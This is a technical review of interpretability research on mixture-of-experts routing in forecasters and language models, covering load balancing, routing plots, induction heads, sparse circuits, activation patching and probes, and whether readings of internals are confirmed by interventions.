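Left alone, a router tends to send almost everything to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss, a penalty for using the experts unevenly. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{softmax}(P h_i) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1} \right\|^2$$

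Here $P$ is the router's matrix, $h_i$ is the hidden vector of input $i$, $N$ is the number of inputs and $E$ is the number of experts. The loss is zero when every expert receives an average share of $1/E$, whatever the inputs contain. If the utility's model has four experts and 70 per cent of its windows come before working days, perfect balance requires at least three experts to share those windows, so someone reading the plot might look for three kinds of working day even if all those windows need the same treatment.

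Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that a small training batch of text covers only a few subjects, so balancing the experts within the batch spreads each subject over many experts. The utility would have the same problem if each of its batches came from a single customer.

Balancing can also hide what all inputs have in common. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write each hidden vector as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the shared part. They prove that when router scores are small, nearly minimising the loss makes the entries of $P\mu$ nearly equal. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change a softmax, so the shared part has almost no effect on the routing. If every window has a strong daily cycle, the routing plot may not show it, although every expert depends on it.

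In practice, the balancing loss is only one term in training, so its effect should be partial. The researchers found signs of the effect in gpt-oss-20b, a language model from OpenAI, but not in Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the experts without such a loss. The loss may not fully explain this difference, because Trinity-Mini's developers also used a different optimiser, and the model's hidden vectors didn't become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

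### Similar series, same expert

In *Multi-Modal Time Series Prediction via Mixture of Modulated Experts*, Zhang, Maatouk and colleagues (2026) plot the routing of the seven channels in ETTm2, another dataset of electricity-transformer readings. Channels 4 and 5, which look quite different from the rest, go mostly to expert 1, while the others go mostly to expert 2. The researchers conclude that the division into experts is meaningful rather than arbitrary.

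They support this only by observation, and an untrained router could produce the same plot. A router's scores are a linear function of the hidden vector, so

$$\|P h_i - P h_j\| \le \|P\|\,\|h_i - h_j\|$$

for any matrix $P$, trained or random. Series with similar hidden vectors get similar scores. With two experts and random router weights, the chance that two inputs go to different experts is the angle between their hidden vectors divided by 180 degrees. If channels 4 and 5 pointed at right angles to the other five, and the vectors within each group were nearly parallel, an untrained router would separate the groups about half of the time.

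Zhang and colleagues also added experts to three existing forecasters and reported an average improvement of 2.83 per cent. Some of the gain may come from the extra parameters, since in DLinear, for example, several linear experts replaced a single matrix.

The clusters are clearer in AME-TS, a forecaster whose developers tied its routing to named regimes. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AME-TS*, note that experts start out interchangeable, so random initialisation can decide which expert takes which role. To prevent this, they trained a small network to score each series for forecastability, seasonality, trend and sparsity (how often values repeat). They assigned specialised experts to each property, and kept others as shared experts for series with weak or mixed scores. From the scores they computed a preferred distribution over experts, $q(e \mid X)$, and penalised the router's own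 distribution $p$ for departing from it:

$$\text{KL}\big(p(e \mid z_t)\,\|\,q(e \mid X)\big)$$

where $z_t$ is the hidden vector of one patch of series $X$. After training, the router works without this guidance.

In a two-dimensional projection of the router's scores, series from the same regime lie closer together than in a standard mixture-of-experts model. However, the regime labels that colour this plot come from the same small network that guided the training, so the plot mainly shows that the penalty worked. That is useful to know, since the router might have failed to learn the regimes from its hidden vectors, but it isn't independent evidence that the model discovered the regimes or that its forecasts depend on them. Colouring the points by a property not used in training would test the first claim, and sending seasonal series to the experts for sparse series would test the second.

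The accuracy tests are better evidence for the regimes. Guided routing beat standard routing, and dropping any of the four properties made forecasts worse. Guidance also made the routing more stable. During further training on Walmart sales, Wang, Xue and colleagues tracked how often each patch's top expert was the same as at the start. Agreement fell from about 0.90 to 0.84 for AME-TS, which had no guidance in this phase, and from about 0.73 to 0.40 for the standard model. By the end, a routing plot of the standard model made at the start would have been out of date for most patches.

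### Planted patterns and named experts

Ballard, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Irregular Time Series into Interpretable Temporal Patterns with Mixture-of-Experts*, tested routing on data with known structure. Their model, MoTIF, predicts the next value in an irregular sequence such as a record of card payments. It has 11 experts, each with a fixed meaning. Five represent calendar cycles, such as hour of day, and six represent memory over spans from a minute to a year. Training pushes each expert's attention towards a formula for its pattern. The hour-of-day expert, for instance, should weight a past event by

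$$\exp\big(4(\cos\theta - 1)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the difference in time of day, with 24 hours as a full circle. An event at the same hour gets 1 before normalisation, and an event six hours away gets 0.018.

They generated sequences that each followed one pattern and checked whether the matching expert received the largest router weight. It did for 82.9 per cent of the cyclical sequences and 38.9 per cent of the others, where chance would give 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. FAME, a similar model whose experts have no assigned meaning, scored 8.9 and 9.2 per cent.

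The result is less impressive than the gap makes it seem, because Ballard and colleagues planted the same kinds of pattern they had built into the experts. They also trained the router to imitate a "teacher" that scores each pattern, partly by using the pattern's formula to predict the sequence. The teacher never saw the true labels, so recovering them was a real test of the method. But the teacher can be run without a neural network, so its accuracy would be the natural baseline.

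FAME's score may also mislead, because its experts are interchangeable. FAME could have sent every daily sequence to expert 7 and every weekly one to expert 2 and still scored zero. A fair score would first match experts to patterns, but this probably wouldn't raise FAME's score much, because FAME favoured one expert whatever the pattern.

Readable routing made little difference to prediction. On the artificial data, MoTIF predicted the right range of values 73.5 per cent of the time and FAME 73.3 per cent. On simulated card payments, FAME scored slightly higher, at 66.6 per cent to MoTIF's 66.2, although MoTIF did better on several other measures. FAME also spread the card sequences more evenly over its experts, which shows that an even spread has little to do with specialisation.

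Ballard and colleagues call the routing a structural diagnostic, not a causal one. The way MoTIF combines its experts is another reason for caution. The router mixes the experts' query vectors before the softmax, so the final attention is a normalised product of the experts' attention weights, each raised to the power of that expert's router weight. Suppose expert A divides its attention 0.9 to 0.1 between two past payments and expert B divides it 0.001 to 0.999. With router weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the first payment gets 19 per cent of the final attention, whereas a plain average would give it 54 per cent.

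Interpretable Mixture of Experts, a design that Ismail, Arik and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this difficulty by making the experts themselves readable. As Ballard and colleagues describe it, each input goes to one expert, and each expert is a simple predictor. If that predictor is linear, its coefficients reproduce the forecast exactly, and nobody has to guess what "expert 3" means. With a soft mixture of linear experts, the effect of changing an input has two parts:

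$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\frac{\partial E_i}{\partial x} + \sum_i E_i(x)\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x}$$

Assigning each input to a single expert removes the second sum, except at a boundary where the router switches experts. The coefficients then explain the forecast only until the input crosses the next boundary, and they don't explain why the router chose that expert.

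### Does the assignment matter?

A model with experts usually has more parameters than one without, so better forecasts don't show that the routing is informative. In *Learning What to Share*, Khoury, Omari and Schuster (2026) separated the effect of routing from the effect of extra parameters. They trained DLinear, PatchTST and iTransformer, froze them, and added a correction made by four small linear experts, with two active at a time. As a control, they used one larger correction, shared by all channels, with the same number of expert parameters.

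The table gives the average reduction in squared error relative to the frozen forecaster, in per cent, over eleven datasets and two horizons.

| How the correction is assigned | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correction for all channels | 0.96 | 5.79 | 0.60 |
| Random pair of experts for each channel | 0.85 | 6.27 | 1.18 |
| Channels grouped by how their past predicts their future | 2.32 | 7.95 | 2.24 |
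| Learned mixture for each channel, same for every window | 3.57 | 12.41 | 7.62 |
| Router that reads the current window | 10.46 | 6.46 | 0.49 |
| Router that uses both channel and window | 11.49 | 10.36 | 7.20 |

Random assignment did about as well as a single shared correction, so having several experts helped little on its own. Learned mixtures for each channel did better than both. But these mixtures are fixed after training, so a plot of them can't explain why Monday's forecast differs from Tuesday's.

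On the two Transformers, a router that read only the current window performed within about a percentage point of random assignment. Heat maps of its choices would therefore show changes between windows that added almost nothing to average accuracy. The router did improve DLinear, but it also makes that linear forecaster nonlinear, so Khoury and colleagues warn that the gain need not mean that changing experts between windows helps in general. Their controls do show that the window's content mattered, because error was considerably higher when they trained a DLinear version whose router read a different window from the same channel.

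The benefit of learned mixtures over random ones came mostly from four traffic-flow datasets, where it was 13 to 21 per cent for the two Transformers. On ETTm2, the dataset in Zhang and colleagues' plot, it was below 1 per cent for both Transformers and slightly negative for DLinear. The models differ, so this doesn't refute the plot, but it shows that series can look different without gaining much from different experts.

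Khoury and colleagues also built artificial data with 512 channels, for which they could calculate the lowest possible error with one shared forecasting rule and with a separate rule for each channel. They then measured how much of the gap between these two errors each method closed, beyond what a shared correction achieved. With the most distinct channels and a horizon of 96 steps, learned mixtures closed 79.2 per cent of the gap and the router that read only the window closed $-0.3$ per cent. The channels needed different rules, but it was not possible to tell from a short window which rule a channel needed.

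Their most direct evidence is an intervention on this artificial data. When they shuffled the fitted mixtures between channels and left the experts and the forecaster unchanged, the error rose in every permutation they tried. It would not have changed if the experts were identical, so the experts differed in function and the assignments mattered. The test doesn't show what each expert does. There is also little reason to expect one neat group of channels per expert, since letting every channel use all four experts lowered the errors a little further.

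### What experts do in language models

Researchers have studied routing in more detail in language models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested five of them and found that tokens with similar hidden vectors received similar router scores. They describe this similarity between hidden vectors as both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but their measurements support only sufficiency, because tokens with very different hidden vectors sometimes had similar scores. Two inputs that share an expert may therefore have little in common.

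They then took solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions, written by 60 models, and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 per cent of the work, and measured the overlap between two sets by their Jaccard similarity. The overlap was about 60 per cent both for solutions to the same question by different writers and for solutions to different questions by the same writer. It was much higher for two attempts at the same question by the same writer.

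The 60 per cent figure means little by itself, since two random sets that each contained three-quarters of the experts would overlap by about that much. The comparison is more informative, because changing the writer altered the routing about as much as changing the question. The later layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read texts as different as an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon. The routing diverged once the model began to generate an answer.

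Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde give a more hopeful account. They suggest that each expert serves several narrow, unrelated features, and that earlier researchers failed because they looked for one broad subject per expert. They found these features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden vector as a short list of active features, many of which people can describe. They sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning and, for each expert, took the 20 features that best predicted its selection. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average. A single subject would give 1 group and random features about 16.6, so the experts' features were varied but more related than chance would produce. One expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

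They then gave one language model examples of each expert's features and had it describe when the expert was active. Another model used the description to predict the expert's activity in new text. The average F1 score was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for a list of each expert's most frequent tokens and 0.26 for always predicting that the expert was active. For OLMoE, a smaller model, it was 0.60 compared with 0.34. The descriptions clearly improved the predictions, but about half of the positive predictions for gpt-oss-20b were still wrong.

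Neither research team finds that an expert usually corresponds to one recognisable subject, and both say that load balancing on small batches can work against such specialisation. Both also look to the hidden vectors to explain routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that understanding routing is at least as hard as understanding those vectors. Lasy and colleagues make progress by partly decoding them, and their explanations tend to be worse where the autoencoder reconstructs the vectors less accurately.

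A forecaster with four experts would have the same shortage of experts if its data included working days, Saturdays, Sundays, holidays, heatwaves and cold snaps. At least one expert would have to handle more than one kind of day, so a name such as "the weekend expert" might describe only part of its work. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether an expert's inputs resemble each other or only need similar processing. The utility could investigate this by forcing each window through each expert in turn and recording which forecasts get worse.

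## Cases in which a reading of internal weights was confirmed

Some readings of a model's internals have been confirmed. In the best cases, researchers examined weights or other internal values, predicted how the model would behave after a particular change or on a new kind of input, and then tested the prediction. The clearest examples come from language and protein models. Time-series studies are newer, and their results are more mixed.

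### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head in a language model that continues repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Hurricane Laura" and the word "Hurricane" appears again, the head attends to "Laura" and makes it more likely as the next word. A forecaster with such a head would find an earlier stretch of load similar to the current one and copy what followed it.

This pattern is easy to see in an attention map, and it suggests that these heads are responsible for in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better by using what came earlier in it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this by removing heads and by comparing models of different depths. An induction head needs two layers because an earlier head must record at each position which word came before it. One-layer models can have heads that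 copy words, but they lack the large gain in in-context learning found in two-layer models. As *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises the supporting results, induction heads appear abruptly early in training, and removing them eliminates most in-context learning.

Removing most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of their score, because when a model gets worse at ordinary prediction, the context can help with more words.

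In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found that removing just 1 per cent of the induction heads substantially reduced the models' ability to learn from a few examples in the prompt. Removing a whole head also removes its value vectors, so this result alone can't show that the attention pattern was responsible. They therefore ran a second test in which they kept the heads and blocked only the induction pattern, and performance fell about as far. This directly supports reading an attention map, because the second test changed the weights that the map shows.

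*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) retested the claim on eight small models and narrowed it. Every model had a head with a nearly perfect induction pattern, scoring between 0.869 and 0.978, where a random head would score about 0.011. In three of the models, removing the top head reduced in-context copying more than removing any of 24 random heads did. In the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or insignificant, so a nearly perfect pattern didn't show how much the model depended on that head. Other heads may have taken over, as they can when GPT-2 completes a sentence with one of two names.

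The retest also removed the feed-forward block in the same layer, which did at least as much damage as removing the head. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head. This doesn't show that the head is unimportant, because a block is a much larger part of the network than one head. But a picture of attention alone would leave out much of what the copying requires.

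### Contacts in folded proteins

Readings of protein models can be checked against structures measured in laboratories. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, so two amino acids far apart in the chain can end up in contact. In *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), Vig, Madani and colleagues studied Transformers trained to fill in missing amino acids. They found that some attention heads put far more of their attention on pairs in contact than the rarity of such pairs would predict. In *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners* (2020), Rao, Meier and colleagues fitted a simple regression that predicts contacts from the attention maps. Fitting it took only about 20 proteins of known structure, and it worked on proteins outside that set.

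The models were trained without protein structures, so the agreement can't come from a pattern the developers built in, as it might with a router trained to follow named regimes. The agreement is strong evidence that the attention weights contain information about contacts.

That claim is about the data, though, and neither result shows that the model uses a contact when it fills in an amino acid. The regression also used known structures to select heads. A utility has no measured list of the past hours that its load depends on, so it couldn't select heads this way.

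### Training for readable weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code in a way that made the weights easier to read (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

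Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model with similar accuracy on code. Performance on a task dropped severely when the researchers deleted its circuit and kept the rest of the model.

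The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

The circuit for closing lists led to a more demanding test. Python writes a list in square brackets, so a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues found a head that attends almost equally to every token and averages a signal that is active only at opening brackets. With $m$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, its output is proportional to

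$$\frac{m}{n}$$

and a later head decides whether this is large enough to close two brackets. Two brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 50 give 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. If this reading is right, the model should close too few brackets at the end of a long nested list. It should also close too many after a comment that contains stray opening brackets. Both errors occurred. The complete model, with nothing removed, made the mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

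The circuit predicted a failure that would be hard to guess from the model's behaviour on short lists, so nobody had to judge whether the circuit looked sensible. An attention map would not have been enough to predict the failure, because the counting head's map is almost uniform, like the grey blocks in Wen and colleagues' bracket models, and the useful information is in the value vectors.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's work. Even in sparse models, some concepts are spread over several nodes that also do other things.

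Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on children's stories and found that the search for small circuits can mislead. One model chose "he" or "she" using an attention head that attended strongly to the person's name. In the extracted circuit, the same head attended equally to every token and worked only because the remaining value signals were active on names. Drori also invented a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit that was over 95 per cent accurate, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task.

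Some circuits also failed on sentences where the full model succeeded. Drori searched 100 times for a circuit that picks "him" or "her" in sentences about two people of opposite sexes. Many of the circuits from successful searches got nearly every sentence wrong when both people were the same sex, although the full model got 81 per cent of those sentences right.

Drori mostly set the removed parts to zero instead of their averages, and concedes that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to the search, not to sparse training. It weakens the evidence from small circuits that perform well, but has little effect on the prediction about long lists, which Gao and colleagues confirmed on the complete model.

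### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested readings of single learned weights. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program $f$ that describes those places. To check the description, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ applies and computed

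$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

where $L_0$ is the original model's prediction error, $L_\varnothing$ the error without the weight, and $L_f$ the error with the weight restored only at the described places. A good description has a recovery near 1, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers almost nothing. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model passed perfectly with the description "the words *import* and *from*".

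| Model | Descriptions that pass on the text used to write them | Descriptions that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

In Pythia-70m, about one in eight of the nonzero weights sampled seemed to have a clear meaning, but almost none of those meanings held on new text. Likewise, a researcher's interpretation of a forecaster's heat map from a single window may not hold on new data.

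The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes. They can refer only to nearby words, so a weight with a clear but more abstract role would still fail.

### Patching and removing features in time-series models

Activation patching copies an internal value from a model's run on one input into its run on another and measures how the output changes. Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues applied it in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (2025) to a model that uses 25 time steps of sound to identify which of nine people spoke a Japanese vowel. The model was 97.6 per cent accurate. They took a recording it had misclassified, with a probability of only 0.11 for the right speaker, and patched in values from a recording of the same speaker that it had classified with near certainty.

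Patching all the heads in the first layer raised the probability of the right speaker by 0.89, and patching only head 6 raised it by 0.68, more than any other single head. Patching measures effects on the output, which an attention map can't do. Kalnāre and colleagues also plotted head 6's attention, which was concentrated on a few time steps, especially near the end. They treated the plot only as a source of ideas for further tests.

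The results are weaker evidence of what head 6 does in general. In a second pair of recordings, from another speaker, head 3 had the largest effect (0.19) and head 6 the second largest (0.15). Patching the first layer had the largest effect of any layer in both pairs, but patching all its heads brings in a lot of information from a recording that the model already recognises. Patching in a recording of someone else would be a useful control, to separate the effect of the right speaker's features from the effect of disturbing the model. The effects were also not additive, since the increases from patching head 6 at each time step separately sum to 0.43, well short of 0.68.

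Other researchers have intervened on learned features, using sparse autoencoders like those in Lasy and colleagues' study of routing. Such a network turns a hidden vector $x$ into a list of features $z$ and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the largest $k$ entries and sets the others to zero. Kalnāre and colleagues trained a model that uses TopK and found a feature that was most active on recordings of a single speaker, but they didn't intervene on it.

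In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) intervened on a pre-trained forecaster with 710 million parameters. Mishra trained autoencoders with 8,192 features each, set one feature at a time to zero, and passed the rebuilt vector back into the model. Mishra then measured the forecast error with CRPS, a score for probabilistic forecasts where lower is better. All 392 removals made the forecasts worse, and Mishra concludes that every tested feature matters to the model.

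The results from the encoder's last block cast doubt on this. Removing any one of 200 features raised the error by about 2.37, with hardly any variation between features. But when Mishra removed them cumulatively, the error went from 3.59 to 3.58. The likely explanation is that the autoencoder doesn't rebuild the vector perfectly. Each measured increase has two parts,

$$\Delta_j = \big(\text{error}_{\text{rebuilt}} - \text{error}_{\text{original}}\big) + \big(\text{error}_{\text{without } j} - \text{error}_{\text{rebuilt}}\big)$$

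and only the second depends on feature $j$. If rebuilding alone costs about 2.37, every removal looks harmful, even of a feature that does nothing. The fair comparison is with a rebuilt vector that keeps all its features.

The middle of the encoder provides better evidence. Removing a single feature there raised the error by a median of 1.26 and by as much as 38.61. A constant rebuilding error can't produce that difference, so some features probably matter much more than others. Removing 64 features together raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32, a smaller increase than the worst single removal caused, which suggests that the effects partly cancel or that the measurements are noisy. The experiment used 256 windows and four sampled forecasts for each.

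Mishra also labelled features by their correlation with patterns in artificial series. In the middle layer, Mishra labelled 1,024 features as upward level shifts and only 45 as seasonality, and concludes from this that the model relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on cycles. The removals don't test that conclusion, which would require removing the features for level shifts and checking whether forecasts get worse mainly on series with level shifts.

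Researchers think that hidden vectors in language models often hold more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. If a forecaster did the same, an autoencoder with more features should recover more of what the model uses. Yıldırım (2026) tested this prediction in *Superposition Is Not Necessary* by training autoencoders of different sizes on the feed-forward layer of a one-layer PatchTST and replacing the layer's values with the reconstructed ones. Contrary to the prediction, using eight times as many features changed the forecast error by only 0.214 per cent on average, over eight datasets and four horizons.

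Yıldırım then multiplied the ten most active features by five. Forecasts moved by about 0.031 standard deviations on average, and by at most 0.061 in any setting. If the utility's load had a standard deviation of 200 megawatts, the average shift would be about 6 megawatts. So the most active features had little effect on the forecast. The result covers only one layer of a small model, and a feature that is active most of the time may not be the one that matters in a heatwave. The result is consistent with Liang and colleagues' finding that PatchTST can forecast well without its attention weights.

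### What a hidden state contains and what the forecast does

A linear probe is a linear formula fitted to predict a property of the input from a model's hidden vector. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, used probes to find where two pre-trained models represent trends, level shifts and other patterns. They made no interventions, so their results don't show whether the models use the information that the probes read from the hidden vectors.

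Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, measured both in nine pre-trained forecasters. They generated pairs of artificial series that had the same random noise and differed only in one property, such as the slope of a trend. The known rule gives the change $\Delta y$ that should follow in the future values, and the model gives its own change $\Delta\hat{y}$. After subtracting the average from each, they computed

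$$u = \frac{\Delta\hat{y} \cdot \Delta y}{\|\Delta y\|^2}$$

which is 1 if the forecast responds by the right amount, 0 if it doesn't respond in the right pattern at all, and negative if it responds the wrong way. They then divided this by the score of a reference forecaster that knows the generating rule.

Across seven properties and nine models, probes recovered the property almost as well as an observer who knew the rule in 42 of 63 cases. But the median response of the forecasts to a change in the property was only 0.46. Eight models encoded the slope of a trend almost perfectly, yet in three of them the forecast moved in the wrong direction when the slope changed. Timer-XL scored $-0.82$, so if the utility's load began to climb 1 megawatt per hour faster, the predicted climb would slow by roughly 0.8 megawatts per hour. The models have to infer the rule that the reference forecaster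 is given, which could explain a weaker response but not a reversed one.

Yang and colleagues found the same gap when they added trends and waves to real series, though its size depended on the data. The response to an added trend was negative on ETTh1, but it reached 0.89 at the highest strength on the electricity-use data.

They also calculated the change in the hidden state that would produce the correct response for each window, and then made that change. The median response was 1.00, so the later layers could produce the right forecast. Changing the input moved the hidden state in a direction almost unrelated to the calculated change, with a median cosine of 0.028, and 99.6 per cent of that movement had no first-order effect on the forecast. A figure this high is expected, because a 16-step forecast can respond to at most 16 independent directions, while a hidden state has hundreds or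 thousands. Nearly all of any random change would therefore also have no first-order effect.

Steering a forecast by editing a model's hidden state is not evidence that the model normally uses the edited directions. As a control, Yang and colleagues shuffled the target responses between inputs and looked for edits that would produce these wrong targets. A small set of directions, typically 16, was enough to produce both the original and the shuffled targets.

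Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, found a similar gap in Toto, a forecaster for measurements from computer systems. When they blended in hidden states from series that were about to burst, a probe for future bursts responded as intended, but on average fewer than half of the forecasts became burstier than they did when the blended states came from a randomly chosen series. They also compared probes on Toto's hidden states with models that used the raw input. The probes were better at identifying how often a series was sampled (F1 score of 0.766 against 0.633) but far worse at identifying how many series were in the group (0.471 against 0.961). Without that comparison, a high probe score may only show that the answer was obvious from the data.

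### What the successful readings have in common

The confirmed readings were specific enough for an experiment to prove them wrong. One was that a head copies the word that followed the current word the last time it appeared, and another was that a circuit would miscount brackets in long lists. The claim that a model has learned seasonality is too vague to test this way, because it would fit a map with a daily stripe, a flat map or a good forecast.

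These studies also checked the claim with an intervention on the same model or a laboratory measurement, rather than relying on the picture alone. In the time-series studies, the controls often mattered more than the main result, because a constant reconstruction error, a shuffled target or a randomly chosen donor series can reproduce much of what looks like a discovery.

Several of the successes also depended on how researchers trained the model. Gao and colleagues forced most weights to zero. Similarly, exact zeros in neural Granger models rule out an input, and IB-Forecast's closed gates keep blocks of readings out of its final step. In *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework*, Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024) trained the Autoformer forecaster so that some of its parts resemble chosen concepts. This did not affect overall accuracy on six datasets,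 and after a shift in the timing of the data, they could correct the model by intervening on one part. They tried only one architecture.

Only some of this evidence concerns plotted weights. The findings on induction heads and protein contacts support particular attention maps, and those on sparse models support reading learned weights. Kalnāre, Mishra, Yıldırım and Yang and their colleagues studied activations, the values that pass through a model as it runs. Their experiments are a good reason to study the inside of forecasters, but they give little support to the heat maps printed in forecasting papers. The closest precedent for testing those heat maps is Crosbie and Shutova's experiment. A similar test on a forecaster would block the attention that the map highlights, leave the rest of the head alone, and check whether the forecast changes.
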